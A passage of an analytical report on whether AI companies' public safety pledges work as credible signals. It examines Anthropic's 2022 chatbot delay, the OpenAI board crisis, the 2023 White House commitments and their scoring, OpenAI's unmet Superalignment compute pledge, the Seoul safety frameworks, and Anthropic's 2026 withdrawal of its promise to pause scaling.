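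No competitor is known to have slowed down because of the delay, and one may have sped up. Some people who follow AI safety have argued online that OpenAI employees learned what Claude could do and built ChatGPT partly in response, though the person who set out this theory most fully gave it a probability of only about 30%. *The Atlantic* provided better evidence in November 2023, when it reported, citing people who had worked at OpenAI, that the company's leaders ordered a chatbot launch within weeks as rumours spread that Anthropic was developing one. Amodei may have been hinting at the same thing when he said that "a couple of other companies could see the power of the models", though he may have meant language models in general. The rumour probably influenced when ChatGPT was launched, but it is much less clear that OpenAI would otherwise have waited long, since it already had the underlying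 model on the market.

Anthropic's defenders reply that OpenAI chose to launch ChatGPT and is responsible for it. One of them ranked the options from the one that speeds up a race least to the one that speeds it up most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, demonstrating it publicly, and releasing it with great publicity. Anthropic ended up in the middle of this ranking when it could have chosen the last option. There is good evidence for this, because Anthropic had a working chatbot months before ChatGPT and didn't release it. The only evidence that it held back to prevent a race is its own word.

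Both sides can be right, because OpenAI could have learned of Anthropic's progress from a rumour that it had a chatbot without learning that Anthropic had decided to wait. If anything, someone who heard the rumour would have expected a launch. A public announcement might have conveyed the restraint as well, but at the risk of advertising the technology to everyone else.

### The brief in OpenAI's boardroom

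When the CSET brief appeared in October 2023, Toner was CSET's director of strategy and a member of the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the brief criticised OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. She replied that it was an academic paper. According to The Week's *Who is Helen Toner* (2023), Altman considered the brief dangerous to the company, especially while the US Federal Trade Commission was scrutinising OpenAI. He wrote to colleagues that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

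Toner emailed the other directors to tell them about the paper and offer to answer questions. The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023) reports that Altman tried to have her removed. His methods are disputed. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* summarises a *New Yorker* report, based on an unnamed source, that he played directors off against each other. In her first long interview about the affair, covered by Fortune (2024), Toner accused him of repeated dishonesty. She has said that he lied to other directors to push her out.

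Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, also objected to the brief. He testified in October 2025 that he had found it a strange thing for a director to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate". At one point he supported removing Toner. Yet within weeks he was urging her and two other directors to dismiss Altman, which suggests that he had objected to the brief not only out of loyalty to Altman.

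The board fired Altman on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave. Toner lost her seat. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that her paper about costly signals caused Altman's firing. Toner has said that the press greatly exaggerated the paper's role. At a trial in 2026 she testified that there was "no one single cause" and pointed to a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman told the same court that he was honest and trustworthy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment quoted by Willison (2023), argues that the paper was a pretext for removing Toner, because without her Altman would have had a temporary majority and could have filled the board with allies. That explains why her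 seat mattered, but it is an inference about Altman's motives.

The episode does show that publishing a judgement of a company's signals can harm the person who does it. Toner's co-authors had no OpenAI board seat to lose. Her position also gave readers a reason to doubt her fairness, whichever company came out better, and it did not give her reliable information. She has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*, describes Altman telling the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that it had approved one. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, have rejected her account of events. If she is right, though, even a director could not check OpenAI's safety claims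 without other sources inside the company.

### Claude 3 and a promise nobody had written down

In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised that its largest version beat competing models on most common tests. Some people who had admired the 2022 delay were angry because they believed Anthropic had committed not to release a model better than any already available.

No such commitment turned up in writing. The closest was in the strategy document of March 2023, in which Anthropic said "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". This was weaker than a promise, and Anthropic gave it as its reason for not publishing certain research. Sceptics also argued that a company trying to raise billions of dollars was unlikely to have pledged never to sell a better product than its main competitor.

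The belief had other sources. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei with much the same understanding as Gwern. Others said they had heard it from Anthropic employees. That several people formed the same impression from different conversations over several years is fairly strong evidence that someone at the company encouraged it or at least let it stand, but weak evidence that Anthropic itself had promised anything. Critics thought the company should have corrected a misunderstanding that had helped it win support, while defenders attributed the misunderstanding to wishful thinking by people who were afraid of a race.

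Withholding Claude cost Anthropic sales in 2022, but it attached no penalty to releasing a better model in 2024. Observers had read too much into the delay by treating this sunk cost as if it tied the company's hands. When Anthropic released a leading model, some of them imposed an audience cost by trusting it less, but they could not agree on what commitment it had broken, and the company could reply that it had never made one.

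One participant in the argument suggested that companies make a kind of commitment between a vague intention and a solemn vow. A company would state a policy, follow it until deciding to change it, and promise to announce any change clearly and publicly when it happened. By then several developers had published safety frameworks that worked roughly this way.

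## The 2023 safety pledges, checked against later conduct

The main safety pledges of 2023 were in writing, unlike the promise that critics accused Anthropic of breaking in 2024. In July 2023, Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments at the Biden administration's request. The same month, OpenAI separately promised a share of its computing power to research on controlling superhuman AI. Enough time has passed to compare both promises with what the companies did.

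### What the companies promised the White House

The seven companies agreed to:

1. attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about dangers with each other and with governments;
3. protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. mark AI-generated sound and images;
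6. publish reports on what their models can and can't safely do;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The pledges, recorded in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), were loosely worded. The companies would "work toward" sharing information and "commit generally" to empowering trust and safety teams and protecting children. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier". A company could conclude that it didn't have to publish a safety report on a new model slightly weaker than the best one on the market. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the threshold for them from the industry frontier to the company's own most powerful model.

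Some commitments called for outside oversight, but Fortune (2023) noted on the day of the announcement that they didn't specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The document set no reporting date or penalty. The White House described it as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation covered the same issues. An opportunistic company had little reason to refuse, since signing required almost no sacrifice and brought good publicity.

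### How the signatories scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies that had signed. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met the indicator, so leaks, news reports and outside analysis didn't count.

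| Signed | Share of indicators met | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13.3% |

The average across all 16 companies was 53.3%. The July signatories scored much higher than the September ones, and the researchers suggest that their business practices already fitted the commitments more closely. Inflection signed in July but scored below the September average. The other six July signatories were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models. Being a large frontier developer may therefore explain a high score better than signing early does.

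Outsiders could learn very little from a company's signature. OpenAI and Apple signed essentially the same commitments and scored 70 percentage points apart, although Apple had only five months to publish anything before scoring ended. In signalling terms, this was close to a pooling outcome.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17% in the paper's abstract but 23% in its detailed scores. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed scores, though the text lists it among eleven companies with zero. The companies' next-lowest score was 34%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

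The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated content, but half the companies earned those points automatically because they made no audio or image models. All 16 reported their models' capabilities. Wang and colleagues observe that the market already rewards companies for this.

These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. Only the sixth commitment required companies to publish much, so a company could lose points on model-weight security for sensibly keeping its precautions secret. The scoring could also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

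The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything. OpenAI, for example, had spent eight months on safety work for GPT-4 before the White House commitments existed. The researchers recommend that companies report what they have done about each commitment, perhaps six months after signing, partly to show whether they acted differently because of the pledge.

Developers that start out open can also become less so. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which uses different indicators, has scored six companies in all three of its editions. Among those six, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023, but fifth and sixth in 2025.

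### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI's other promise of July 2023 was to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to Superalignment, a team it was setting up to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. "Compute" means computing power. Keeping this promise would have been expensive, because chips the team was using couldn't also train or run products.

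Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that amount. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that it got far less through OpenAI's ordinary quarterly budget, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The team did publish some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

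Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, two days after Sutskever left. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people, less than a year after forming it, and reassigned those who remained.

OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and said OpenAI needed to "keep elevating" its safety work. They described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about controlling future ones. Their reply, as Kahn reports it, gave no account of the 20%.

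Kahn's sources were anonymous, but their accounts agreed on the main point and they had good reason to hide their names. OpenAI required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Even so, the people best able to check the pledge had reason to fear losing money if they spoke up.

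They would also have struggled to say exactly when OpenAI broke it. According to one source, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. Suppose the chips that OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The promise then has at least three readings:

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the capacity every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
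| A fifth of one year's capacity, spread evenly | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A fifth of one year's capacity, mostly at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

On the third reading, OpenAI could have given the team a single unit in the first year and still been on schedule. The words "secured to date" reduced the promise further by excluding every chip the company acquired later. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled each year, it would have done 1,500 units of work over the four years. The most generous reading would have given the team 5.3% of that, and the other two readings 1.3%. Many people remembered the pledge as 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which is also how it appears in Kahn's headline.

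Outsiders could not see how much computing power OpenAI had or how much of it the team used, so they could learn of a breach only if employees risked their jobs or shares by talking to a journalist. An opportunistic developer could have made the same promise and been credited for it for months, including by the safety researchers it hoped to hire.

OpenAI may still have been sincere in July 2023. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems got worse after November, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and lost his influence in the company. That would fit a sincere promise whose main defender could no longer argue for it. Another source said the shortage had troubled the team from the start, which would suggest that OpenAI's managers never planned to provide as much as promised.

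Breaking the promise did OpenAI some harm. At least six other safety researchers left in the months around the team's collapse, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he had lost trust in the company's leaders. The researchers also had other grievances, so it is unclear how many would have stayed if the team had received the chips it was promised.

A checkable pledge would have stated what OpenAI was measuring, when it would deliver and who would confirm it. For example, OpenAI could have promised the team at least 5% of the chip-hours on all its computing clusters in every quarter for four years. An outside auditor could have calculated the share from the clusters' records and published it within 45 days without revealing the total, which OpenAI might reasonably want to hide from competitors. OpenAI could also have agreed to make up any shortfall by buying the same number of chip-hours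 for safety researchers elsewhere, so that a breach would cost it money even if the public didn't care.

Such a pledge would still need to define safety research. Otherwise the company could relabel product work, or the team could run pointless jobs to fill its quota. Even if the company met the 5% honestly, the figure would measure only how much it devoted to the problem, not whether it was making progress.

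### The Seoul deadline

The next round of pledges, unlike the previous one, had a deadline. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the following summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (reproduced by AGORA, 2024), each company would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable. If it couldn't keep a model's risks below them, it would not develop or deploy the model.

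Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the companies that had done so shortly after the deadline. By then, four companies had joined the original sixteen.

| Position by March 2025 | Original signatories | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic, Nvidia |
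| Published a draft | xAI | |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | |
| Published nothing | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Some companies published their frameworks in the week of the deadline, which is good evidence that the promise affected at least the timing. After the deadline, the pressure seems to have gone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still counted the same twelve companies in December 2025. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had no framework by mid-2026, two years after signing.

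Publishing a document was also easier than meeting the whole commitment. Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that ten of the original sixteen companies had not fully met it, including Meta and xAI, which had both published something. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their rules. But a company that copied the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable.

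The wording is a bigger problem for anyone using the frameworks as signals. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and often left unclear who would decide. Several judged the danger of their own models relative to what competitors had already released. In February 2025, critics questioned whether a framework fulfilled the Seoul commitment if a company could set it aside when its rivals did worse.

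The Seoul text contains no exception for competition, so the critics had a point. But it lets each company choose its own thresholds and change its approach later, provided it publishes the change and its reasons. A company that wants to release a model above its threshold can therefore raise the threshold first, though outsiders could compare the old and new versions.

### The July 2026 review

The summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index* compared AI companies' 2023 safety pledges with their later conduct. The Index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic risks from AI. On 7 July, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026)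 attributed the finding to "a new third-party review", which was the Index.

The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies: Robert Trager, Tegan Maharaj, Sharon Li, Sneha Revanur, Yi Zeng, Stuart Russell and David Krueger. The experts graded against an absolute standard and chose how much weight to give each indicator. Not every expert graded every area, and the institute averaged the grades it received.

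Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 (a C+) on a scale where an A is 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The finding that made the news concerned pledges to stop if a model became too dangerous. Four companies had weakened or abandoned theirs:

- Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what competitors did.
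- OpenAI had left itself room to adjust its safety requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.
- Google DeepMind had in effect dropped the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.
- Meta had also backtracked on pausing, though the review gives less detail.

One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Readers have reason to treat the grades with caution. Axios pointed out that several of the experts share the Future of Life Institute's worries about advanced AI, and Mistral complained that the method penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify. The institute says it could not verify companies' official reports and had to assume they were truthful. The finding about pause pledges depends less on the experts' opinions, because it rests mainly on published documents that others can compare. *Evaluating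 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. That support is only partly independent, because the institute used indicators and evidence from SaferAI, which produced that study.

Only five of the nine companies had published a framework, and four of those five weakened theirs. The fifth, xAI, had little to weaken, because the reviewers found nothing in its framework that connected a breached threshold to a decision about release. The other four companies, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, had no framework to weaken. A count of weakened pledges therefore makes the companies that promised most look worst. The experts' grades partly offset this. Anthropic still got the highest mark for safety frameworks, a B-, while the four companies without a framework got a D- or an F.

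## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its withdrawal in 2026

Anthropic's pause commitment was the best-known attempt by an AI developer to restrict its own future choices. The company made the commitment in September 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026, without ever having paused under it.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted on 19 September 2023, based the safeguards a model needed on what it could do (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it made a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely than search engines and textbooks already did, or if it passed half of a set of tests for the ability to survive and copy itself without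 human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic needed security that would probably stop criminals and terrorists from stealing the weights and would make theft expensive even for a government. It could deploy the model only if world-class experts had tried to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed.

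Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards. It planned to test for danger every three months and whenever a model's effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided a warning could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and remain below that level. After a warning, Anthropic would stop training until it either showed that the test had been too cautious or put the next level's safeguards in place. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

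Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It added in a footnote that if other companies' language models posed a catastrophic risk, that did "not mean it is acceptable for ours to". In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, Anthropic said that it was adopting the policy "unilaterally" and that the commitment to pause was perhaps the policy's most notable feature.

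### The right to amend

Anthropic could change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors. It didn't need anyone else's consent. It had to publish a change before acting on it, but could then do so immediately. The company expected most changes to be small, but foresaw a "substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe.

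This freedom limits the penalty for breaking a promise. In the earlier example of a safety pledge, a penalty of 11 was enough to stop an opportunist from signing in bad faith. Suppose the opportunist can now amend the pledge before skipping the tests, and that the penalty for this is only 5 because it can say that it followed its own rules. It gains 10 from outsiders' trust and 12 from skipping the tests, so signing and then amending yields 10 + 12 − 5 = 17, compared with 12 for never signing. Raising the penalty for an open breach to 100 would not deter the opportunist, because it would amend the pledge instead of openly breaking it.

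Anthropic had a good reason to keep the right to amend. In 2023 nobody knew how to test for many of these dangers, and the company described the work as building an aeroplane while flying it. Some amendments made the policy stricter, for instance by adding a threshold for models that speed up AI research. But every new version also loosened something:

| Version | What Anthropic loosened |
|---|---|
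| 2.0, October 2024 | Lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, and allowed itself to lower safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define tests for the next level before building models at the current one |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Stopped requiring level 3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Withdrew the promise to pause |

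Anthropic published its reasons for the changes. For example, it lengthened the testing interval after finishing one round of tests three days late, and said that the three-month rule had led to rushed work. It narrowed the security standard in the same month that it first applied level 3 safeguards to a model, arguing that the dangers in question didn't depend much on insiders. Each reason is plausible, but together the changes show how a company can relax a demanding rule shortly before it applies, without ever breaching it.

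A notice period would have made the promise harder to abandon. If any loosening had taken effect only six months after it was announced, Anthropic could not have responded to a competitor's release by loosening the promise a week later.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no such promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding and include security strong enough to stop governments from stealing the most dangerous models. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to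 following them alone.

The company kept its existing level 3 protections and added three things:

- A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments" and that it will grade its own progress.
- A Risk Report, due every three to six months, gives Anthropic's view of the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It must explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risk.
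- Outside experts must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one.

If Anthropic goes ahead with a model largely because competitors' models are already dangerous, its board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

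Appendix A contains what is left of the promise to delay. It covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
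| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these covers a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is when a promise to pause would require the greatest sacrifice.

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause in other situations and would "strongly consider" doing so. This reveals little about its intentions, since any company is free to pause. A second April update constrained the company more, because it let the Trust demand an external review and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 8 July, requires the company to disclose in general terms when it redacts a public report. It also narrows the group of employees who must receive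 a completely unredacted report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The same update again revised the definition of a highly capable model. A model doesn't count if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it by as much. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

The new promises are easier to check than a promise about some future emergency, and Anthropic has so far acted on them. It published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one goal almost three months early by completing an automated system for finding ways past its biological weapons safeguards, though Anthropic both set the goal and judged that it was met.

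### Anthropic's reasons

In a post introducing the new version, Anthropic (2026) said that the old policy had worked in some ways. The company had built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because it needed to meet the level 3 standard, and had done so at reasonable cost. This is some evidence that the promise tied Anthropic's hands, at least while keeping it was affordable.

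Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than expected. By 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the results were too uncertain to make a strong case, and American politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

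The higher levels also looked impossible for Anthropic to reach alone. It cited a report in which the think tank RAND judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined these levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would violate the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's main argument was about collective action. If one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would no longer be able to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen" but wanted to change the policy before it did.

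Anthropic's argument against pausing is reasonable about the direct effects of a pause, but it leaves out what others might learn from one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund give their own views and point out that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious. Anthropic said it would not pause because there was no collective action, but a pause might have prompted that action. They think a Risk Report that calls the danger unacceptable while justifying a release would get much less of a reaction.

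### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Anthropic didn't release a model in violation of the old policy, and it followed the procedure for changing that policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn". Critics judge the change by what people thought Anthropic had promised. Zvi Mowshowitz collects many of their statements in his blog post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and agrees that the company broke its word.

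Their best evidence is what Anthropic's own staff used to say. When someone complained that the first policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic can't have read it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. According to Semafor, a board member used the same image after the rewrite to describe what Anthropic now wanted to avoid.

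Hubinger replies that he was explaining where the lines were, not claiming that they would never move. His comment can be read that way, but someone deciding whether to trust Anthropic is unlikely to have done so. Drake Thomas, another employee, thinks that Anthropic and many of its staff, himself included, presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as more ironclad than they were, and that this deserves criticism. He also says that staff had wide access to early discussion of something like the new policy in January 2025. Four months later, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still included its public commitment not to deploy without safeguards.

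The timing matters because Anthropic had already benefited from the promise, and a later loss of trust doesn't undo those benefits. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, argues that the promise helped the company dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agrees that it played some role in recruitment.

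Critics conclude that outsiders should discount similar promises. Habryka wants people to say that Anthropic "intends" to do what the new policy describes, because he thinks a company's commitments aren't firm if it keeps experimenting with them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, says he never believed the old policy and asks others to stop being surprised. Mowshowitz gives more weight to what a company does under pressure now than to what it says it will do later. He has promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever accepts a long and costly pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported a delay of at least six weeks in November.

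Anthropic did build the level 3 safeguards it had promised, so discounting all such promises equally would go too far. A promise deserves more skepticism the more the company would lose by keeping it and the more easily the company can rewrite it.

Williams and Freund were fairly negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and version 2.0 had made its safeguards depend on competitors. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. The second option would have tempted Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added. The old policy similarly tempted it not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund prefer the third option, though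 they would have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum budget for the roadmap's goals. They also note that Anthropic still mostly grades its own work.

Even Mowshowitz thanks the company for announcing the change in advance. Unlike a quiet breach, an open withdrawal lets outsiders stop relying on a pause that wasn't going to happen. It may also be evidence about Anthropic's type. The company drew months of criticism for revising a promise that nobody was yet asking it to keep, when a more cynical company might have left the text alone and hoped the question never came up. But an opportunist might also have withdrawn the promise in February 2026, because dropping it on the day of a dangerous release would have looked much worse.

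### Promises that depend on rivals

Ten months earlier, in the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI had said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

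The two companies' clauses differ in where they start:

| | Starting point | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full safeguards | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Full safeguards | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A lower set of safeguards | Anthropic has a clear lead, or strong evidence that all relevant rivals are careful |

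OpenAI's trigger is the easiest for outsiders to check, because a release is public. Anthropic's 2024 clause could require guessing what a rival was about to do. Under Anthropic's 2026 policy, the company has to delay only if it has good evidence about its competitors, so it can go ahead when it is uncertain.

A company gives up less by keeping a conditional promise than an unconditional one. In the earlier example of two competing companies, if the rival is equally likely to be careful or to rush, always being careful is worth 5 on average and always rushing is worth 6. Matching the rival is worth 10 when both are careful and 4 when both rush, an average of 7. So a company that would never promise to be careful on its own may be willing to promise to match its rival. If both companies make that promise and believe each other, both can be careful.

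The advantage of matching depends on judging the rival correctly. A mistake earns the company 0 or 8, an average of 4. If the company is wrong one time in three, matching is worth 6, the same as rushing, and if it is wrong more often, matching is worth less. A promise that applies only when every rival is careful is also less likely to apply when there are several rivals. If each of four rivals independently has an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four are careful is only 41%.

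Such a promise is also weaker evidence of a developer's type. An opportunist that expects at least one other developer to be careless can safely promise to be careful if everyone else is. Outsiders can instead learn from how hard a company tries to bring the condition about, for example by publishing evidence of its own precautions or pressing for regulation. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's lobbying has fallen short of what its own argument requires.

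### What the withdrawal cost Anthropic

If audience costs are large, a company that publicly drops its best-known safety promise should suffer for it. Anthropic lost trust among people who work on AI safety. By November 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was reporting an open split between the company and prominent members of a movement that had been among its closest allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

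These critics had other complaints. The best-known resignation was that of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left in September 2026 because he thought Anthropic was reckless to keep developing advanced AI. He later spoke at a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI. No one has shown that he or anyone else left because of the policy change. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, so a few departures wouldn't slow it much, although losing experienced safety researchers could have a larger effect.

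Investors don't seem to have minded the withdrawal. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November stock market flotation, plus $26 billion from a private placement. Its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day but later fell closer to $1 trillion. Some investors may even have welcomed the withdrawal, since a pause would have cost them money.

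No customer is known to have left over the withdrawal. Customers want better models, which a pause would have delayed. Anthropic's general reputation also held up fairly well. The Future of Life Institute's experts criticised the withdrawal in July but still gave the company the highest grade. Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's terms at about the time it withdrew the promise, and this won it admirers who might otherwise have judged it more harshly.

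Nobody can observe how Anthropic would have done if it had kept the promise, so its success doesn't prove that the audience cost was zero. But any financial cost was too small to see, and the clearest loss is that informed outsiders now believe its promises less. That loss of trust could hurt Anthropic later if it needs rivals or governments to trust an agreement, but it is a weak deterrent for a company deciding whether to give up billions of dollars in sales.

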